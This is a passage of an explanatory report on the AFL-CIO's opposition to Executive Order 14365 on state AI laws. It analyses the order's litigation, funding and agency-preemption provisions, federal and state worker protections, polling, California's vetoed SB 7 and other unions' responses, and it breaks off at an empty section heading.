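# The AFL-CIO's Opposition to Trump's December 2025 Executive Order on State AI Laws

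## What the executive order does to state AI laws

The AFL-CIO (American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations) is the largest federation of labor unions in the United States. Its member unions, which it calls affiliates, represent nearly 15 million workers. The federation had 63 affiliates in 2025 and 65 in 2026.

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which directs federal agencies to act against state laws on artificial intelligence. The AFL-CIO condemned the order and promised to support states that challenged it in court. Some press reports cite the order by the wrong number or by the title of an earlier draft.

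Federal law preempts, or displaces, state law where the two conflict or where Congress has reserved a field to itself. A federal agency's regulations can also preempt state law, but generally only when Congress has given the agency authority to do that. An executive order announces the president's policy and instructs executive branch officials. It is not a statute or a regulation, so it cannot void state AI laws, as Charlie Bullock (2025) explained in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* for the legal research group LawAI. Companies still had to obey those laws after Trump signed the order in December 2025. But Trump could tell agencies to sue, withhold money and build a case for preemption later.

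Trump issued the order after Congress had twice declined to preempt state AI laws itself. In the summer of 2025, Republicans put a moratorium on states enforcing their AI laws into a large budget bill. Its sponsors then narrowed it considerably. According to Bullock, the last drafts would have put a state's broadband money at risk only if the state accepted a share of $500 million in new funds. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove the moratorium. Supporters tried again with the annual defense bill, but Congress left the provision out in December.

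A draft of the order leaked on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast (2025), a trade news outlet, reported that it already contained the threat to broadband funds. Bullock compared the draft with the signed version and found the substance almost identical, though the tone had changed. The signed version dropped an attack on California's SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, and a passage dismissing catastrophic risk from AI as speculation. It also added some language on child safety.

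The order could target many state laws. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to a count by the tracking firm Multistate.ai that S&P Global cited. Trump named only one, a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

### Suing the states

Section 3 of the order gave the Attorney General 30 days, until 10 January 2026, to set up an AI Litigation Task Force. Its "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The Justice Department can clearly sue, but finding a winning legal argument is harder. Trump suggested two grounds, that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, and added a catch-all for laws "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment."

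The commerce argument rests on the dormant commerce clause. Courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power over interstate trade that states may not unduly restrict that trade, even when Congress has passed no law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made this argument against state AI laws in September 2025. Bullock thinks it would probably fail against the most commonly cited laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that state laws generally survive unless they purposely discriminate against out-of-state businesses, and even proponents of the argument usually concede that the AI laws don't.

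Proponents prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court can strike down a law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits. But the rule the Court struck down in that case required Arizona cantaloupe growers to pack their fruit in Arizona, and the Court distinguished it from safety legislation. To strike down New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for large AI developers, a judge would have to decide that its safety benefits are too small to justify its burden on commerce. Under *Ross*, that kind of policy choice belongs to legislatures. Meanwhile, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that New York had opened registration for developers and that the law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

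Few existing federal regulations on AI could conflict with a state law. Bullock also pointed out that any company facing a costly and plausibly preempted state law could sue without the government's help. In December 2025, Bullock knew of no such suit against the most notable state laws.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged Colorado's SB 24-205 in federal court on other grounds. The law required developers and users of certain AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning "unlawful differential treatment or impact" on groups with protected characteristics such as race or sex. It covered software for mortgage lending, student admissions and selecting job candidates, so it was partly a law about work. Trump claimed in his order that the law might force AI models "to produce false results." On 24 April the Justice Department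 (2026) moved to join xAI's case. This appears to be the government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law, according to *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), a note to employers from the law firm Proskauer.

The department argued that Colorado was violating the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintended disparities between groups and by excusing discrimination meant to advance "diversity" or redress past wrongs. It used neither of the grounds that Trump had suggested. The announcement quoted the heads of the department's Civil Rights and Civil Divisions and didn't mention the Task Force.

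The department's challenge to the diversity exception looks stronger than its challenge to the rest of the law. The definition includes the word "unlawful," so the statute reached only disparities that some other law already forbade. A court could still side with the department on the rest of the law, but it would probably have to cast doubt on a good deal of older discrimination law to do so.

Colorado backed away from its AI law, the one state law that Trump singled out for criticism, before any of that could matter much. Its attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request for a preliminary injunction, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The law was due to take effect on 30 June, and by the start of July the state had changed it. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed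 Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the law as "since-revised," while Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, called the regulations "already repealed."

The law already had powerful opponents within Colorado. Governor Jared Polis, the Democrat who signed it, had come to dislike it so much that he supported broad federal preemption to get rid of it. Efforts to amend it were also under way when xAI sued. Federal pressure may have sped up the outcome, but it's hard to show that the order did more than that.

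The department has since intervened against at least one other state, in a more limited way. In August 2026 it filed a statement of interest supporting xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). A statement of interest lets the government give its view in a case without becoming a party. In November the department announced another AI task force, separate from the one in the order, to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).

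### The list of "onerous" laws and the broadband money

Much of the rest of the order depends on an evaluation of existing state AI laws, which Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish. The evaluation must identify "onerous" laws and those that the Task Force should challenge. At a minimum, it must include laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. As authority for the evaluation, Trump cited the statute that sets out the functions of the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The evaluation needs little more authority than that because it is an opinion about state laws, and it binds no state.

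The Commerce Department's evaluation of state AI laws was due on 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Jenner & Block wrote in a May newsletter that the department still hadn't published it, and there has been no sign of it since. The broadband condition can't work without the evaluation, although the Task Force can still sue.

That condition concerns the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD, a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to bring high-speed internet to places without it. In 2025 the administration changed the program's rules to favor the cheapest technology over fiber, and roughly $21 billion was left after the states planned their construction. This remainder, called non-deployment funds, is for purposes other than building networks. States have discussed spending it on digital literacy,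 devices and lower bills. Section 5(a) gave NTIA 90 days to issue a notice making any state with an "onerous" AI law ineligible for non-deployment funds, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

It is hard to say how far federal law allows NTIA to withhold BEAD money over a state's AI laws. The order cites the part of the BEAD statute on allocating and awarding the money, but states could argue that Congress wrote a formula for dividing the funds and never authorized NTIA to withhold a state's share over an unrelated policy. Trump tried to connect the two by having the notice explain how a patchwork of state AI laws threatens broadband projects. Bullock found this hard to take seriously, and it is difficult to see how a disclosure rule for AI developers would prevent broadband construction.

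States also have a constitutional argument. The Supreme Court held in *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981) that Congress must state grant conditions clearly, and that the federal government can't surprise states with new ones after they have accepted the money. Congress passed the BEAD statute in 2021 and NTIA allocated the funds in 2023, but the condition about AI laws came only with the order. States have won on similar facts. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department couldn't make its grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. The judge held that the condition exceeded the department's statutory authority, was arbitrary, and violated the Spending Clause. The ruling could still be overturned on appeal when Bullock described it.

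But the BEAD statute is less favorable to states than the transportation laws were. It exempts NTIA's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency's action as arbitrary. It also requires courts to uphold those decisions unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might get around these limits by arguing that NTIA acted entirely outside the statute, but courts accept that argument only in narrow circumstances. Bullock said "no one knows for sure" whether the administration can lawfully withhold the money.

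NTIA hasn't yet taken the question to court. On 6 March 2026 its head, Arielle Roth, postponed guidance on how states could spend the money and which states might be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Days later the House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) wrote to Roth that NTIA had no power to limit how states used the money. In June Roth promised the guidance for "this summer," according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

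On 3 September, NTIA instead offered to fund more construction at newly identified locations. It left other uses to "subsequent guidance" (quoted in Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). The next day, the agency indicated that this guidance would not come soon (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). Six senators from both parties were still asking for it on 30 September (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). In early November, states received their lists of locations for the construction round, which Neenan described as the start of a nine-month process (*States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*, 2026).

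The non-deployment funds have been on hold for every state. A state with no AI laws has waited as long as California has, and the senators complaining include Republicans from Maine and Louisiana. NTIA had approved every state's final construction plan by late August, although California and Illinois still needed sign-off from another agency.

The order can still affect what states do. Bullock considered its funding provisions the part most likely to do so, because a legislature may drop a bill to avoid years of litigation that it would eventually win. Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, whom Bullock quotes from the moratorium fight earlier in 2025, argued that small conservative states with large rural populations need BEAD money, while California and New York can afford to do without it and keep enforcing their laws.

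Section 5(b) extends the idea to the rest of the government. Every agency must review its discretionary grants, those it has some freedom in awarding, and determine whether it may make them conditional on states not enacting conflicting AI laws. A state that already has such a law could still qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. This could involve much more money than BEAD, since federal grants to state and local governments total about a trillion dollars a year and more than a quarter of that is discretionary.

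Trump cited no statute for this and set no deadline. Its legality will vary by grant, depending on how much discretion Congress gave the agency and whether the grant relates to technology. States would raise much the same objections as with BEAD, and here they could usually also invoke the Administrative Procedure Act. A condition on a future grant is easier to defend than one on money that a state has already accepted.

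### Preemption by agency

Two sections of the order seek to preempt state laws through agencies that Congress has given some power to regulate. Section 6 directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard would probably preempt SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The chairman has 90 days from the publication of Commerce's list to open the proceeding, so that period hasn't begun if the list hasn't been published.

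The order doesn't identify the FCC's authority for such a standard, and there may not be any. The Communications Act lets the commission regulate telecommunications services, and an AI model isn't one. The Supreme Court has also become much less willing to let agencies find large new powers in old statutes. Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption, studied the FCC route and called it "a Quixotic exercise in futility."

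Section 7 of the order gave the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 90 days to issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs." The commission published a proposed statement on 1 July 2026 (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*), sixteen weeks late, and took public comments until 31 July.

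Under this reasoning, consumers expect an AI system to give them accurate answers, so a company that steers the answers toward some other goal without telling them may be deceiving them, which Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says this remains true when the company does it to comply with a state law "such as Colorado's recently revised Artificial Intelligence Act." State law would then require what federal law prohibits, so federal law would override it.

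The law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* classifies the FTC's proposed policy statement as guidance rather than a rule, and guidance generally can't preempt state laws, although a company could cite it in court. Two digital rights groups, EFF (2026) and EPIC (2026), told the commission that it lacked the authority to preempt these laws. As far as Bullock could tell, the FTC had never before used the deception ban to preempt a state's civil rights or consumer protection laws. The original Colorado law also didn't appear to require untrue outputs.

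The commission may also have undercut its own argument by acknowledging that a company might avoid deceiving anyone if it is truthful about what its model aims to do. If a company can follow the state law and tell its customers so, it can comply with both state and federal law, which mostly removes the conflict that the preemption theory depends on.

### The proposed statute and its exemptions

Only Congress could do directly what the order attempts indirectly, and section 8 reflects this. In it Trump told two White House advisers, David Sacks (AI and cryptocurrency) and Michael Kratsios (science policy), to draft a recommendation for a federal law preempting state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. He set no deadline. The White House released a National AI Legislative Framework in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination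 Law* (2026) connects the framework with the Colorado intervention as part of the same policy toward the states. The constitutional objections to the rest of the order mostly don't apply to this section, since Congress can preempt state law. But a recommendation has no legal effect until Congress enacts it, and Bullock thought the most likely outcome by far was that Congress wouldn't.

Section 8 is also the only place where the order exempts anything. The recommendation may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on:

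- child safety
- AI computing and data center infrastructure, apart from generally applicable permitting reforms
- state governments' own procurement and use of AI
- "other topics as shall be determined"

These exemptions limit only what the White House may propose to Congress. The Task Force could still sue over a child safety law, and an agency could withhold a grant because of one. Some conservative commentators expected officials to leave such laws alone, but the category is not clearly defined. The Minnesota filing shows that the department is willing to oppose a law that comes close to fitting it.

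Worker protection isn't on the list or among the aims Trump set for a national framework in the order's opening section, which mentions children, censorship, copyright and safeguarding communities. The word "worker" does not appear in the text published in the Federal Register. The recommended statute could therefore preempt a state law that stops employers from firing people based on a software score, unless the two advisers chose to spare it as one of the "other topics."

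## The AFL-CIO's argument for state worker protections

The AFL-CIO condemned the order almost immediately. According to the financial news site Benzinga, the federation accused Trump of empowering technology billionaires at workers' expense and promised to support states that challenged him in court. The original statement has not been found, so its exact wording is uncertain.

The AFL-CIO's *2025 Year-End Report* (2025) accuses the administration of having "repeatedly threatened to preempt all state AI laws that protect working people," but doesn't name the order. The report mentions a House vote of 11 December, so it can't predate the order.

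The federation had made its full argument earlier in the year, against the two attempts in Congress to pass a moratorium. In May 2025 its government affairs director, Jody Calemine, wrote to House members about the version in the budget bill (*Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI*). Calemine called the states "our last line of defense" while Congress failed to regulate AI. He also objected to the moratorium's exception for state rules that carry criminal penalties. Under that exception, a state that wanted to stop a misuse of AI would have to make it a crime, and workers would have to rely on prosecutors instead of enforcing their own rights.

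On 15 October the federation launched its Workers First Initiative on AI. The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the initiative's principles, which cover eight priorities: collective bargaining, limits on harmful uses at work, copyright, training, a role for workers in research, transparency, government purchasing and civil rights. The most specific demands concern automated decision systems, software that makes or guides decisions about people. The federation wants employers to tell workers what data they collect and get their consent. It also wants a human to review automated decisions, and workers to be able to appeal those on scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing.

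The AFL-CIO (2025) wrote to the House again on 20 November, this time about the defense bill. A draft of the order had leaked the day before, but the federation's president, Liz Shuler, addressed only the legislation. The federation's criticism of billionaires also predated the order. In its press release for the October launch, Chrissy Lynch, who heads the Massachusetts state federation, said that Trump and Vice President Vance had given "billionaire tech executives the green light" to run over workers' rights and jobs.

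The AFL-CIO argues that AI already harms people at work and that federal rules don't prevent this, so removing states' authority to regulate AI would leave workers unprotected. It also argues that states have begun to act and that the public wants rules.

### Harm at work and the federal laws that remain

Calemine listed harms by industry. He said secret algorithms set nurses' schedules and patient assignments, employers monitor warehouse workers even in bathrooms, and generative AI takes the work and likenesses of writers and performers. He gave no figures for how common these practices are.

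The federation's claim about jobs was its weakest at the time. Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025) reported the October principles alongside research from the Yale Budget Lab, which had found no clear disruption to the labor market in the nearly three years since ChatGPT's release. That finding covered the whole economy up to October 2025, so it doesn't rule out losses in particular occupations or later losses. The federation was also inconsistent about job losses. In October it wrote about what should happen "if AI does lead to job disruption," but five weeks later Shuler wrote that employers were using AI for "slashing jobs."

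But the case for state laws doesn't depend on mass unemployment. If software wrongly flags someone as a poor performer and the employer fires them, that person has lost a job whatever happens to total employment, and the law determines what they can do about it.

Shuler wrote that preemption would let technology companies operate "without meaningful oversight or enforceable safeguards." This goes too far, because several federal laws apply to employers whether or not they use AI:

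- **Discrimination.** Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act cover decisions made with software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California allowed applicants over 40 to pursue age claims together against a maker of hiring software in May 2025.
- **Safety.** The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. That can include a dangerous pace of work set by an algorithm.
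- **Organizing.** The National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to spy on or punish union activity. Unionized employers must usually bargain over technology that changes working conditions.
- **Layoffs.** The WARN Act requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, whatever the reason for them.

These laws leave two kinds of gap, the first in enforcement. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which challenge neutral-looking practices that disadvantage a protected group and don't require proof of intent. This is the kind of discrimination hiring software seems most likely to produce, since nobody has to intend it. Workers can still sue, but they must find out how the software works at their own expense. The National Labor Relations Board's acting general counsel also withdrew a 2022 memo proposing limits on electronic surveillance.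 Regulators have no specific federal safety standard for the pace of work, so they must prove the hazard case by case.

Federal law also has no general requirement that private employers tell workers when software has scored them, have a person check the result, or hear an appeal. There are narrow exceptions, such as the notice job applicants get when a background report counts against them. A union contract can supply these rights, but only about 10 percent of US workers have a union, as Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*. So the AFL-CIO is roughly right about notice, human review and appeals, but wrong if it means that workers would have no federal protection at all.

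### How many state laws concern work

Both letters say that all 50 states have introduced AI measures and about 40 have passed some. This is roughly accurate, as E&E News' *Trump goes to war with states over AI* reported bills in every state as of July 2025 and about 100 laws enacted in 38 of them. Three states accounted for a quarter of the bills.

The federation's count covers anything "related to AI, algorithms, and machine learning." Many such laws deal with political deepfakes, chatbots or state agencies' own software. Neither Calemine nor Shuler separately counted the laws about work, and that number is much smaller than 40. *New Executive Order Targets State AI Regulations*, from the benefits company NIS Benefits, names California, Illinois, Texas and Colorado as states that restrict discriminatory AI, including in employment decisions.

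Even these four states differ a lot. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, and has barred discriminatory uses. Texas forbids only intentional discrimination, which federal law already forbids. Colorado has since revised its law. California acted through regulations under its existing civil rights law. Other states also have protections. Maryland, for example, requires an applicant's consent before an employer uses facial recognition in an interview. But fewer than "about 40" states protect workers from AI, and the "important work in the vast majority of states" that Shuler warned preemption would stop mostly concerns other subjects.

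Some useful protections also come from laws that aren't about AI. A 2021 California law requires large warehouse employers to disclose their quotas and bars them from enforcing any that keep workers from taking meal, rest or bathroom breaks. The law applies whether a manager or an algorithm sets the quota, so a campaign against AI laws probably wouldn't affect it.

The federation needs Congress to enact the parts of its agenda that states couldn't enact even if the federal government left them alone. Copyright is federal law, and the National Labor Relations Act already preempts most state rules on private-sector collective bargaining. States can protect a performer's likeness, regulate their own agencies, bargain with their own employees, and write the rules on notice and human review.

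The letters were about a moratorium, which, unlike the order, could have made state AI laws unenforceable. Six months after Trump signed the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The federation's conclusion that workers would lose their protections therefore applies better to the bills the letters opposed than to the order.

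### What the public told pollsters

Shuler's letter correctly quoted a Gallup poll in which 80 percent of US adults wanted the government to keep its safety and data security rules for AI, even if that slowed development. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reported that only 9 percent preferred developing AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules, and 11 percent were unsure. Support for rules was 88 percent among Democrats and 79 percent among Republicans.

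The October press release claimed more loosely that 80 percent wanted "strong rules." Gallup had asked about maintaining rules but didn't ask which ones. Vigers and Lall reported nothing about workplaces or about whether states should be the ones to regulate, so the 80 percent could include people who wanted a single federal law and no state laws.

Later polls covered state regulation. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters. Half would let states act until Congress passed federal rules, another 20 percent would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 16 percent would bar states from regulating AI (AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026)). An advocacy group's poll calls for some caution, but question wording alone probably doesn't explain a margin that large.

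The public prefers federal to state leadership on AI rules, though. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead over the states. A Fox News poll of registered voters found that 54 percent would give the technology industry a great deal of responsibility for AI rules, compared with 51 percent for the federal government and 39 percent for state governments.

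These results are compatible, since most people seem to want federal rules but don't want to stop the states in the meantime. That view is close to the federation's position. The results are better evidence than the Gallup figure, though they came too late for the 2025 letters. None of them measured opinion on rules specifically for AI at work.

### One set of rules or fifty

Businesses that support the order object more to having to follow many different worker protections than to any particular one. The US Chamber of Commerce praised the order as a win for small businesses, according to NationofChange's *Trump order targets state AI laws as critics cite Big Tech influence* (2025). The reasoning is that a large company can hire lawyers to track 50 sets of rules and spread the cost over millions of customers, but a small one can't. Trump went further when he signed the order, saying companies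 that needed 50 approvals could "forget it" because a single hostile state could block them.

State AI laws mostly don't require approvals, so Trump's version is hard to take literally. The Chamber's concern is more serious. For example, a small company might sell software for ranking job applicants. New York City requires employers to get an independent bias audit before they use such a tool. Illinois requires notice to the applicant, and California's civil rights regulations require employers to keep the data for four years. One product could meet all these rules, but the company has to learn about each one, customers will ask it for the paperwork, and another legislature could add something next year.

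Employers would prefer to lose this "growing patchwork" of state laws, as Niloy Ray of the employment law firm Littler called it in *Trump Moves To Pre-empt State AI Laws With Executive Order* (2025). The order cites the number of state bills as a problem, but Paretti, another Littler lawyer, noted in *President Signs Executive Order to Limit State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that "few if any" of them had become or were likely to become law. That understates how many passed, since states enacted 145 laws in 2025, but the burden does come from enacted laws rather than bills.

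In a joint statement published by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, the AFL-CIO and several unions asked Congress for baseline protections that would be "a floor, not a ceiling," so that states could go further. They conceded that "not all states are taking action," but argued that a fixed national standard would soon be out of date because the technology changes so quickly.

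A federal floor would help workers in states that have done nothing, which state authority alone can't do. But it wouldn't give businesses the uniform rules they want. A company would still have to check whether each state had gone beyond the federal minimum, and few national companies can avoid the states with the most ambitious rules, because those states are large markets. The two sides therefore disagree about whether uniformity is worth giving up the stricter protections that some states would choose, as well as about whether to have a federal law.

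Federal law lets states add to worker protections in some areas but largely prevents it in others. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and employers manage with different minimums in different states. Title VII lets states ban more kinds of discrimination than it does. But in 1974 Congress largely displaced state regulation of employee benefit plans so that a national employer could run one plan everywhere.

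Rules on AI at work look more like minimum wage laws. An employer usually knows where its workers are and already follows local rules on pay, breaks and leave, so it can add a notice or a human review in one state without changing anything elsewhere. A developer can't so easily train a different model for each state. The case for a single standard is therefore stronger for laws on how companies build advanced models than for laws on how employers use software to manage people. Companies that sell hiring tools fall in between. The Chamber's argument about small businesses could justify exempting them, as Colorado's original law partly did for employers with fewer than 50 workers, but it doesn't require removing the rules for everyone.

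### California's bill on dismissal by software

This argument assumes that states will use their authority if they keep it. California is a good test of that assumption because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Democrats also controlled its legislature and the governor's office.

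In 2025, California State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 7, which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. The California Federation of Labor Unions, the AFL-CIO's state federation, sponsored the bill. The federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, also co-chairs the AFL-CIO's national task force on state AI policy.

The bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire a worker, or to "deactivate" a gig driver or courier by removing them from the company's app. An employer that relied mainly on the software would have needed a human reviewer to check its output against other information, such as a supervisor's evaluation or the worker's own files. Employers would also have had to tell workers in advance that they used such systems, and to notify anyone they disciplined or fired with the help of one. Workers could have asked for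 the data behind the decision.

This was a fairly modest protection. Most American workers are employed at will, so an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid, or for no reason. A human reviewer could have looked at a bad score, agreed with it and fired the worker anyway. SB 7 offered workers a chance to catch mistakes and some information to use in a later complaint. Federal law lacks these procedural rights, which closely match the human review in the AFL-CIO's October principles.

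The legislature passed SB 7 in September 2025, over the opposition of the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October, two days before the AFL-CIO launched its initiative. In his veto message he agreed that unregulated use of these systems could harm workers. But he thought the notice requirements would cover businesses using harmless tools and that the restrictions on employers were too broad. He also wanted to see how new regulations from the state's privacy agency worked before adding a law.

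Newsom had a point about the bill's breadth. Its notice rules covered many employment decisions besides dismissal, so a business using ordinary scheduling software might have had to send notices that gave its staff little information. But that was a reason to narrow the notices, and not much of a reason to reject having a person check a dismissal. The privacy agency's regulations partly overlap with the bill, but employers don't have to comply with the rules on automated decisions until January 2027. They also apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $26 million, and mainly where software replaces human judgment.

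McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947, though it is unclear whether that bill got further than SB 7. A co-chair of the AFL-CIO's task force called Newsom's 2026 executive order on AI "not helpful" because it offered more research instead of action, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

Trump's order had nothing to do with the veto of SB 7, which came two months earlier. California had the authority to require human review of dismissals, its legislature was willing to do so, and a strong labor movement backed the bill, but the governor still rejected it. Shuler seemed to recognize the problem in April 2026, when she talked about pressing politicians of both parties. "We have so much potential with legislation, but no one has the will," she said, as quoted in the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*.

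## How other unions and state officials opposed the order

Two months after vetoing SB 7, Gavin Newsom accused Trump and David Sacks of "running a con" with the order. *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (Governor of California, 2025) lists the kinds of California law he thought Trump was threatening, including rules on advanced AI models, child safety, sexual deepfakes, robocalls and performers' digital likenesses. Of the laws listed, only the protection for performers was mainly about work.

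The AFL-CIO needs to win the arguments over both whether states may regulate AI and how strictly they should regulate employers. A governor can agree with the AFL-CIO on the first and with the Chamber of Commerce on the second. Most of the order's critics in state government sided with the AFL-CIO on state authority, but far fewer had plans for the workplace, and even the unions had different priorities.

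### What the other unions objected to

The Communications Workers of America (CWA), an AFL-CIO affiliate with members in telecommunications, media and customer service, took the position closest to the federation's. CWA accused Trump of acting "on behalf of his tech billionaire supporters" to stop states from protecting jobs and privacy. It also wanted workers affected by a technology to guide how employers introduce it, which fits the AFL-CIO's October principles.

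CWA added that Trump was "holding communities hostage" by threatening money for rural broadband. The threat concerns a union of telecom workers because states could use leftover BEAD money to develop the telecom workforce, according to Broadband Breakfast's *164 State Lawmakers Urge Release of Billions in Obligated BEAD Funds* (2025). But the order's BEAD condition covers only this leftover money, not the money for building networks.

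The stage employees' union IATSE, an AFL-CIO affiliate with over 170,000 members in film, television and live events, conceded more to Trump, agreeing that the administration and Congress should establish a national framework for AI and that federal policy should protect copyright. But it objected to blocking the states before Congress had acted, which it called "an invitation for lawlessness." The AFL-CIO also wants a federal law, but only one that lets states go further. IATSE probably wants that too, since it opposed "any attempt to strip states of their right to protect working people," but it didn't explicitly ask for it.

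Film workers rely on Congress for copyright law, but they also wanted help from the states. Danny Lin, president of the Animation Guild, told California lawmakers at a hearing that week that AI threatened nearly 40,000 jobs in the state's film, television and animation industries. The Markup reported that more than 100 film workers attended and that many supported a bill that would require AI companies to disclose the copyrighted material they train on.

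The performers' union SAG-AFTRA, another affiliate, later moved closer to the White House. It "strongly supports" the March 2026 legislative framework, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*, although others criticized the plan for overriding state laws. A union mainly worried about copyright and likeness can get much of what it needs from a federal law. A nurse or warehouse worker who wants a human to review an automated decision would gain nothing from copyright and likeness provisions, and could lose a state law requiring that review.

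The two big teachers' unions talked mostly about children. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) is an AFL-CIO affiliate with 1.8 million members. The National Education Association, which has nearly 3 million, is not part of the federation. Both compared AI with social media, which they said had harmed children because governments failed to regulate it. Neither mentioned job losses, though AFT accused Trump of putting technology companies ahead of "educators, nurses and other workers."

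AFT called the order "likely illegal" but said it did not object to AI as a tool. It had set up a National Academy for AI Instruction, and it praised Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI for working with it. NEA (2025) was warier of AI and mentioned its environmental harms. Like CWA, it objected to the order's threat to states' broadband funding, which it said would deepen inequality. These statements suggest that a union's response depended more on who its members were than on whether it belonged to the AFL-CIO.

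The teachers' emphasis on children probably has wide appeal, but it helps the AFL-CIO's case less than it might seem, because the White House was more willing to compromise on child safety than on any other subject. "Kid safety, we're going to protect," Sacks said in Michigan Public's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* (2025), but that promise did not protect state rules on automated hiring and firing.

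### The Illinois law on community college teachers

Troy Swanson, legislative chair of the Cook County College Teachers Union, thought the order was undermining a labor law, Illinois's HB 1859. He wrote in *Executive Order to Block State AI Regulation* that the law draws "a bright line" by letting only humans award academic credit in community college classrooms.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0201*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires community colleges to have a qualified individual teach each course. Teachers may use AI to "augment" their courses, but a course may not use it "as the sole source of instruction" in place of a faculty member. The act contains nothing about credit or grading, so a college could apparently have software grade every essay if a qualified person taught the class.

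The bill's Senate sponsor, Mike Porfirio, said it would "protect the jobs of our teachers" as well as students' education, according to Illinois Senate Democrats. They noted that California had enacted a similar law in 2024. The act protects jobs to some extent, because a college can't entirely replace a course's teacher with AI. But it sets no limit on how many students one teacher can handle with AI's help, so a college might still be able to employ fewer teachers.

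HB 1859 is also an unlikely target for the administration. It governs how public colleges staff their courses and requires nothing of AI developers. Trump asked his advisers to draft a federal statute that exempts state governments' own use of AI, and a rule for public colleges plausibly fits that exemption. Swanson's argument is stronger for future laws. His union wants humans to control grading, evaluation and employment decisions, and it wants protections against job displacement. If Illinois imposed similar rules on private employers, no exemption in the order would clearly cover them.

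### The letters from state and local officials

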